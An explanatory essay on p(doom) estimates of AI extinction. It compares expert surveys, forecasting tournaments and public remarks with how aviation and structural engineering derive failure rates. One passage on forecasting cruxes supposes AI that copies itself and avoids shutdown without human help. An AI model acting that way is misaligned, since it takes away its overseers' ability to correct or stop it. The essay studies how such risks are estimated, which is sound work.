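# Can subjective probabilities of AI extinction be communicated like engineering failure rates?

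## What does a stated 10% chance of extinction claim?

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes estimate the chance that it will kill everyone. Such an estimate is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1, usually given as a percentage, that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen, given what they know. People in the field informally call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they use "doom" to mean different things. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some mean literal extinction. Others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

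The most familiar numbers that engineers attach to disasters are frequencies. A frequency is the share of many similar trials in which an event occurred. For example, a crash rate of one in several million flights for a type of airliner comes from counting its crashes and flights. Frequencies and p(doom) estimates are both given as percentages or odds, and people outside the field often interpret a p(doom) as they would a crash rate.

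Many people heard one that way in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Huamani (2026) reported an overnight audience of more than 100 million in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and two days after the post Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views.

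The passage of Coxon's warning quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives no percentage. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company really do think the technology might wipe out humanity. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online. He was worried about systems that might soon develop and improve themselves.

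Another article that week, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, compared the number to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. The article suggested that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas people outside hear a safety alarm. The computer scientist Cal Newport was among those who heard an alarm. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he read the posts as a company's staff announcing that they were building what they took to be a weapon of mass destruction. He was angry even though he doubts that systems of the present type can become superintelligent on their own.

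### The plane and its engineers

The aviation comparison was more than three years old by then. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) opened *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay in The New York Times of 24 March 2023, by asking readers whether they would still board a plane if half the engineers who built it told them there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on it. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian; Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of how technology companies release their products. Their next paragraph linked this scenario to a 2022 survey in which, they wrote, half of more than 700 researchers had given a 10% or greater chance to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from future AI.

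Harris and Raskin did most to spread the plane image. In *The AI Dilemma*, a talk from the same period, they put the question to a live audience. According to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they showed the material to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and the group released the talk as a podcast on the day the essay appeared. Raskin used the image again in a television interview, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, where the presenter, Lester Holt, said "Leave me at the gate!" before he was asked the question.

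The claim changed as it was retold. The survey question asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control future advanced AI, and set no deadline. The Times essay kept the disempowerment clause, but the Center's own summary shortened the claim to a 10% or greater chance "that humans will go extinct". The plane version covers only death, on a flight today. The "over 700" figure was also imprecise. Sundin's fact-check from the same year, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, found that only 162 people had answered the question at issue.

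Sundin also objected that nobody had built the plane or had a blueprint for it, so asking AI researchers about the danger of superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because AI systems have since become much more autonomous and much better at speeding up AI research. But the two versions of the analogy do differ on this point. The 2023 passenger is boarding a finished plane, while the Boeing official in the 2026 version is talking about the next generation of aircraft. The 2026 version is closer to what Hubinger wrote, since he rated the current models as low risk and was worried about their successors.

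### One in ten of what?

If the 10% in the plane story is a frequency, it describes many flights, and we can work out what to expect from them. Richard Feynman did this for the Space Shuttle after the Challenger disaster. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986) calculates that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman asked where such faith in the machinery came from. At the engineers' figure, daily launches would destroy three or four Shuttles a year.

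The same translation shows how extreme 10% is by aviation's standards. *Airliner Crashes that Shouldn't Have Happened* gives a hypothetical case in which a type of airliner has one fatal crash in 300,000 take-offs and each aircraft flies about three times a day, or roughly 1,000 times a year. A fleet of 300 would then lose about one aircraft a year. If the risk were 10% per flight, the fleet would lose about 80 aircraft on the first day. A passenger who hears "10%" at the gate and reads it as a frequency therefore has good reason not to board.

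Hubinger's 10% cannot be a frequency like an engineering failure rate, because the coming decade will happen only once and there are no similar decades in which to count extinctions. His words "I personally think" present the number as his own belief. Read that way, it means he is a little more confident that AI will kill everyone by 2036 than that he would draw the one red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of ten. Someone else could look at the same evidence and say 1% without either of them having miscounted anything.

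People looking at much the same evidence do differ this widely. Scribner's survey of published views ranges from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who has said 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance at 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, objects to presenting hunches as statistics and points out that nobody has a formula for the odds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes the chance is above zero but has said he has never known how to put an exact number on it.

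A belief of this kind still makes a claim. A person who sincerely holds 10% cannot also be 95% sure that humanity will survive, and ought to treat the danger as seriously as any other one-in-ten chance of the same loss. Nor is 10% a natural way to say "I have no idea", which speakers can convey with a wide range instead. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, has accepted "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" as his range. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

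A frequency comes from a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to estimate its chance. A belief may have no such class behind it. Suppose a commuter wonders whether the 8:15 train will be late. Over the last 100 weekdays it was late 8 times. It snowed on 10 of those days, and the train was late on 4 of them. This morning it is snowing. The chance of a late train is 8% if the class is all weekdays and 40% if it is snowy ones. Both counts are correct, and the commuter has to judge which applies. For AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on that judgement. None of the many past inventions has killed everyone, but the record is much worse for less capable species when a more capable one arrives. Counting cases within either class can't show which one superintelligence belongs in.

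The other term is calibration, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. One day's weather can't show how good her calibration is; that takes many forecasts. Hubinger's statement is a single forecast. If everyone is alive in 2036, that will be what both a person who said 10% and a person who said 0.1% expected. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecast.

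### What the speakers were estimating

These figures mostly describe different outcomes, though news reports present them as rival measurements of one quantity. Wright reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put his p(doom) between 10% and 25%, and Scribner gives the same range as Amodei's estimate for "a catastrophic outcome". Amodei has also described the outcome more loosely. In 2023 he saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", according to Fortune (2023). When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That wording covers many outcomes short of extinction, including some in which no one dies.

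Hinton's 10–20% refers to extinction, and *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports it as the chance over three decades. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives the original wording of several other people's estimates, including those of Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, and Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI. The page is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book that warns against building superintelligence.

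| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period | Stated condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade | none | Axios |
| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | the next three decades | none | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | Axios |
| Christiano | 20% | most humans die | 10 years from the building of powerful AI | someone builds AI that makes human labour obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
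| Mostaque | 50% | AI wipes out humanity | "undefined" | none | If Anyone Builds It |

Hubinger and Hinton come closest to answering the same question, but Hubinger's estimate covers a decade and Hinton's covers 30 years. Whether they agree depends on when the danger is concentrated, which the published numbers do not show. If it were spread evenly over Hinton's 30 years, his 10–20% would amount to between 3% and 7% per decade, well under Hubinger's figure. But few people in this debate think it is spread evenly. If most of it arrives with the first superintelligent systems, and those come soon, then nearly all of Hinton's 10–20% falls within Hubinger's decade and the two roughly agree.

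Christiano's figure is a conditional probability. It applies only if someone builds the AI, and its time period starts then. Hubinger's covers every way the next ten years might go, including those in which nobody builds a superintelligence. To get an overall figure from a conditional one, you multiply by the chance that the condition comes true. A person who accepted Christiano's 20% but saw only a 50% chance of anyone ever building such a system would have an overall figure of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, if AI could do this harm in no other way. A crash rate is also conditional, on the plane taking off. So Christiano's kind of number fits the passenger's question, "what happens to me if I board?", better than Hubinger's does. For anyone who thinks superintelligence might not arrive within the decade, the answer to that question will be higher than the headline figure.

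A stated probability of extinction also depends on an assumption, usually unspoken, about how people will act. *If Anyone Builds It* objects that a single p(doom) doesn't distinguish someone who thinks the world could not prevent a catastrophe from someone who thinks it could but won't. The second person's number is largely a forecast of what governments and companies will do, and it would fall if they did something else.

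One speaker can also hold several of these figures at once. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die and a 46% chance that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" over the same ten years. Wright notes that Hubinger had earlier put existential risk from AI at around 80%. Hubinger's later figure of "more than 10%" does not necessarily reflect a change of mind, because existential risk normally includes permanent disempowerment as well as death, the earlier figure had no ten-year limit, and "more than 10%" is only a lower bound.

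An engineering failure rate needs to specify the failure, the period and the operating conditions. People who state a probability of AI extinction could specify these too, and Hubinger's sentence already gives an outcome and a deadline. But his number would still express one person's confidence about a decade that happens once, with no agreed reference class and no record of similar forecasts to check it against. What would have to be true before anyone could present such a number to the public as a failure rate?

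## How were the published AI risk estimates obtained?

Most of the percentages in the news come from interviews and social media posts, where speakers rarely explain how they reached their figures. Some researchers have collected figures more systematically, by asking many people the same written question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and now questions a standing panel of experts. The figures from these projects are still beliefs, because nobody running them counted failures or calculated a failure probability from a design. But we know whom they asked and how they worded the question, and people in the tournament had some reason to think hard.

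### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In October 2023, the group expanded the survey to six conferences and journals and offered each respondent $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%.

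Both surveys asked respondents to suppose that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also asked directly for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It used several wordings of this question and assigned them to respondents at random.

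| Outcome | 2022 | 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run effect | median 5%, mean 14% (559 answers) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 answers) | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) | 47% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 answers) | 41% |
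| Human inability to control future AI causes extinction or disempowerment | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) | 51% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. A journalist could use the same 1,321 answers to report truthfully either that the typical researcher says 5% or that researchers say 16% on average.

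In the last row of the table, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is 10%, twice the median for extinction from future AI advances of any kind. These medians are inconsistent, because the second category includes the first. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be noise, since different people had answered each question, or could come from the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging an event more likely when it fits a picture they already have in mind. The 2023 survey produced the same two medians from samples four and nine times as large, which makes noise a poor explanation. The gap between the means was smaller, 19% against 16%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, an engineer who estimated a higher probability of failure from one cause than from all causes combined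 would look for a mistake.

Harari and his co-authors took the 10% in their New York Times essay from the narrower question about losing control of AI. If they had used the broader question from the same survey, half the engineers in their plane story would have given the plane a 5% chance of crashing. But their "half" was close to the result from a larger group. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and a quarter gave 0%.

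By 2023 that 48% had fallen to 38%. Answers to the direct questions about extinction hardly changed over the same period, so the drop may not reflect growing optimism. An earlier survey also shows how imprecise these figures are. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of a similar population in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

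### Who replied, and how hard had they thought?

Several researchers criticized the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. The question with five outcomes does require this, but the direct questions about extinction do not, and more people gave answers of 10% or above to the direct questions.

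Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

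Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has answered most of this in *FAQ*. She argues that funders for such work are easy to find, so she has little reason to please any of them, and that much of the money goes on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have signed up out of fear of AI, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

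This is a good reply to the charge that worried people dominated the sample. But it weakens the case for using the 5% as an expert estimate, because people who had at most discussed the matter a few times produced the same median as everyone else. The result gives some support to Dietterich, who doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also gives his view some support, reporting that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

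Grace concedes that the answers are unreliable as forecasts. In 2023 respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better than humans by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the even-odds date was 2116, although an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. She also accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction and how much is disempowerment, and that calling all of it "risk of extinction" can mislead. She defends the more limited conclusion that many people who work in AI do not think it is safe to dismiss the danger, and the survey supports this well.

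Her precautions about sampling make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% band. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, but the most likely reason for much of the gap is that the audience was self-selected.

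### Only 3% name extinction as their main worry

A larger survey seems at first to contradict AI Impacts. Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was named most often, by 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Another 4% named the alignment and control of AI, which overlaps with existential risk. Grace reports a 4% response rate for what appears, from its size, to be the same survey.

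The 3.4% is the share of UCL's respondents who named extinction first, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability its respondents gave. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance of happening and still name another concern first. Even if every AI researcher put the probability at exactly 5%, the UCL team could have found nobody who named extinction first.

AI Impacts' respondents fit this pattern. In 2023, 86% of them thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh of eleven scenarios when ranked by extreme concern. Yet people from the same sample gave median estimates of 5% and 10% for extinction or disempowerment. Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes too far. The UCL result refutes the idea that extinction is AI researchers'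 main worry, but it doesn't measure how probable they think extinction is.

### A tournament with no way to check the answer

A survey respondent spends perhaps 15 minutes on all the questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute wanted people to spend months. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. They made individual forecasts, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers. For this tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 humans remained alive.

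Organisers of forecasting tournaments normally reward people by comparing their probabilities with what happened. That fails here, since the deadline of 2100 is too far off and nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, advocate a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict each other's answers:

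1. A forecaster states her own probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100, say 8%.
2. She also predicts the median answer of some group of other forecasters, say 2%.
3. When forecasting closes, the organisers calculate that group's actual median. Suppose it is 3%.
4. They score her on the distance between 2% and 3%, and reward the people who came closest. Her own 8% has no effect on this score.

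The hope is that a forecaster who expects the others to study the evidence will study it too, so that she can predict their estimates. She can also state an unpopular belief of her own without losing any reward. But she is still predicting opinions, so if the whole group makes the same mistake, the winner is whoever best predicts that mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction, such as persuading other participants or forecasting smaller events on the way to a disaster. These incentives gave people reasons to think about extinction, but did not directly reward them for getting its probability right.

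The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. The median AI expert put it at 3%, or about 1 in 33. Grace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for these medians of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. These intervals estimate how much the medians might have differed if other, similar people had been surveyed. Individual opinions can lie well outside them. The AI experts' interval is so wide because few of them answered. Only 59 AI, nuclear and biological experts did so in total, compared with 88 superforecasters.

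Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference between the AI experts and the superforecasters. The nuclear and biological experts gave a median of 2%, much closer to the AI experts than to the superforecasters, and the 15 specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. People who study disasters seem to give higher numbers whatever their field. They may understand disasters better, or people who already find disasters likely may choose to study them.

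*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-range questions, so we can't yet tell from their record which to believe. Perhaps they failed to persuade each other because the debate wasn't very good. Several participants complained online afterwards that many teammates barely joined in, and one remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

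### Eight weeks of arguing with the other side

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

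At the start of the project, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the project's arguments. This shows that discussion can leave a large disagreement mostly unresolved. Misunderstanding is probably not the reason, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The organisers picked people who disagreed, so these numbers don't show how opinion divides among experts in general.

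Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The project measured each crux by how much its answer was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates. One of the top questions was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

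Short-term facts matter so little because the two groups already agreed on a good deal. Each thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their estimates of harm over the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. A sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is therefore compatible with expecting a substantial risk of such harm in the long run.

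This disagreement stemmed from the choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

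### The standing panel and its two futures

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures predate most of what the public now knows as AI. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), puts questions in successive waves to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe from AI, which the institute defines as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years:

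| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

That 10% is the estimated chance of a catastrophe, which on this definition would kill more than 800 million people but could leave billions alive. The tournament's 3% is for extinction, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that experts have become three times as worried about extinction. The definition alone can change an estimate several-fold. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly six times their figure for extinction.

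The two rows are also conditional probabilities. An expert who held the median view in both rows, and thought the slow and rapid futures equally likely with nothing in between, would have an overall figure of 6% for 2100. An expert who held the same views but was sure of rapid progress would say 10%. Separate estimates for each scenario show that these experts agree about how dangerous each kind of AI is, which a single p(doom) figure would not show.

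Superforecasters were more concerned than experts about at least one AI risk. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave that a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts, across all the panel's early questions, came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from the uncertainty that individual experts expressed about their own answers. When one prominent person gives a single figure, the public sees neither the disagreement among experts nor that person's own uncertainty.

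The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic pointed out an error in how it reported one question. The question had asked forecasters to predict a later judgement by other people, which is easy to mistake for a probability of the event itself. The panel's tenth wave, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits, including longer lives and greater wealth, so it did not update the catastrophe figures.

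### A gap that averaging cannot close

Some of the spread between these estimates comes from asking different people about different outcomes, and better questions could remove that part. The gap in the adversarial collaboration would remain, because its participants already used the same definition and deadline. They listened to each other's arguments for eight weeks, and their final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

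A single figure for the public would depend on how the two groups' final medians were averaged. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is the square root of the product of the two medians, or about 1.5%. The first result is more than six times the second, and nothing the participants learned about AI can show which formula is right. NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the Space Shuttle's failure risk differed even more, by a factor of about 1,000, but every launch gave them more evidence about whose estimate was closer.

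## Where do engineering failure rates come from?

Before Challenger, NASA had never lost a Shuttle, so its managers and engineers had no losses to count and could disagree about the risk by a factor of 1,000. Many engineering failure rates start from a similar shortage of failures. Engineers count failures when there are enough of them, and otherwise calculate a probability from a model of the design. For the most reliable machines, no practical test could check that calculation, so the result depends heavily on how good the model is.

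### Counting accidents

Airline accident rates come closest to the public's idea of a failure rate. They can be calculated by counting accidents and flights, without a theory of how aircraft fail. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, which is 1.32 per million flights, or one in about 760,000.

Someone still has to decide what counts as an accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, reports 85 accidents for the same year, or 2.2 per million departures, in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The two bodies nearly agree on the number of flights, so they must be counting different events as accidents.

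Counting also works less well as the event gets rarer. According to Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO's rate for fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. The 2025 rate amounts to about four fatal accidents in 38 million flights. A count of four is statistically compatible with a long-run average of one to ten a year, so much of the fall could be luck. Deaths rose over the same period, from 296 to 387, because a single crash in Ahmedabad killed 260 people.

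### Calculating a collapse

An engineer designing a bridge has no record of its collapses, and the records of other bridges cover different designs, rivers and traffic. Structural engineers therefore work with two uncertain quantities. The resistance, R, is the greatest load the structure can bear. The load, S, is the greatest load it will face during some period, such as 50 years. The structure fails if R is less than S.

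Take a steel rod that holds up a walkway. The engineer expects R to be 300 kilonewtons and S to be 150. Steel varies from batch to batch, and she doesn't know how heavy the largest crowd will be, so she describes each quantity with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. She gives R a standard deviation of 30 and S one of 25. (The standard deviation measures spread: about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its mean.) She then calculates as follows:

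1. The safety margin is R − S, and its mean is 300 − 150 = 150.
2. If R and S vary independently, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up. The standard deviation of the margin is √(30² + 25²), or about 39.05.
3. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero: β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(variance of R + variance of S) = 150 / 39.05 = 3.84.
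4. The failure probability is the share of the bell curve that lies more than 3.84 standard deviations below its mean. Engineers write it as Φ(−β). Here it is about 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000.

Suppose a colleague agrees with all of this except the spread of R, which he puts at 40. Then β is 150 / 47.17, or 3.18, and the failure probability is about 7 in 10,000. This is twelve times the first engineer's figure, even though both engineers expect the same strength and load and differ only in their judgement of the spread of R.

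The failure probability also depends on the shape of the curve. If the first engineer kept her four numbers but switched to lognormal curves, which have a longer tail of high values, the failure probability would more than double, to about 14 in 100,000.

For ordinary buildings, the Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structural design, set a target β of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The rod meets that target on the first engineer's original assumptions, but misses it with her colleague's wider spread or with the lognormal curves.

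### Why engineers call the result notional

Engineers often call such values nominal or notional. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues explain in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (2025) that the label emphasises how much the values depend on a model and on the available observations. A notional failure probability is useful for comparing designs. If every engineer uses the same curves and assumptions about spread, a bridge with a β of 4 should be safer than one with a β of 3, even if the failure probabilities those values imply don't match the rates at which such bridges collapse.

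The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group, publishes a model code for these calculations. It regards its probabilities as, at best, "best estimates" of frequencies, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, rather than as observable frequencies. JCSS's *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* goes further and calls a frequency interpretation "out of the question" in structural design, because the data are nearly always too scarce or too generic. The committee asks engineers to read the numbers as degrees of belief.

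So a calculated failure probability for a bridge is closer to a subjective probability than most of the public would guess. It differs from one person's hunch because a large group of engineers agreed on the starting assumptions, and under the code, users should revise those assumptions when they get measurements from a particular site or supplier. JCSS also requires the results to be calibrated, meaning that they should be right on average over many decisions. It tries to meet this standard by checking that the calculations lead on average to designs like those that have already served well.

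More data would not remove all the judgement. According to JCSS, choosing between types of curve would take unrealistic amounts of data, even though the choice can greatly affect the answer. JCSS therefore standardises the curves, which makes engineers' results comparable, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

Some imprecision is deliberate. JCSS's *Reliability* allows shortcuts in the calculation as long as they don't overstate β by more than 5% of the target. Even within that limit, if the calculated β meets a target of 4.2 but the true β is 3.99, the true failure probability is about two and a half times the calculated one.

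Even designs that follow the Eurocodes meet the official targets only on average. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* examines a large set of such designs. Their average β exceeds the target, but β varies widely and a fair number of designs fall short. European countries also set some of the codes' values themselves. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared 20 countries and found that calculated reliability varied broadly and was sometimes below the target.

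### What real collapses add

Engineers have long disputed whether it makes sense to compare notional probabilities with collapse records. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, does it anyway. He takes the median of many published calculations for each type of structure and sets it beside the median observed rate of collapse:

| Structure | Calculated failure, per year | Observed collapse, per year |
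|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,500 |
| Dams | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Tunnels | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Retaining walls | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Buildings (without earthquakes and floods) | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

The agreement is surprisingly good for numbers that nobody meant as predictions, and the calculations are mostly conservative. But the medians don't show how widely individual calculations vary. In *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, Proske and Schmid (2022) collected calculations from 21 publications, with results ranging from 1 in 10 per year to 1 in 10 billion billion per year. The table therefore gives some reason to trust the median of many calculations, but much less reason to trust any one of them.

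The two columns also measure different things. A calculated failure occurs when the load exceeds the resistance at one point in a structure, and the damage may be repairable. A collapse brings the structure down, and its cause may be something the calculation omits, above all human error. JCSS's *Target Reliability* applies its figures to structures "as designed (not as built)" and excludes failures from error or ignorance. JCSS names gross errors, such as a designer's blunder or a builder leaving out bolts, as one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from observed failure rates.

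Proske finds that most types of structure collapse less often than the calculations suggest, even though the calculations leave out human error. He attributes this to hidden reserves of safety from cautious assumptions and quality checks, which the equations also leave out. If he is right, the close match in the table is partly the result of these two omissions offsetting each other.

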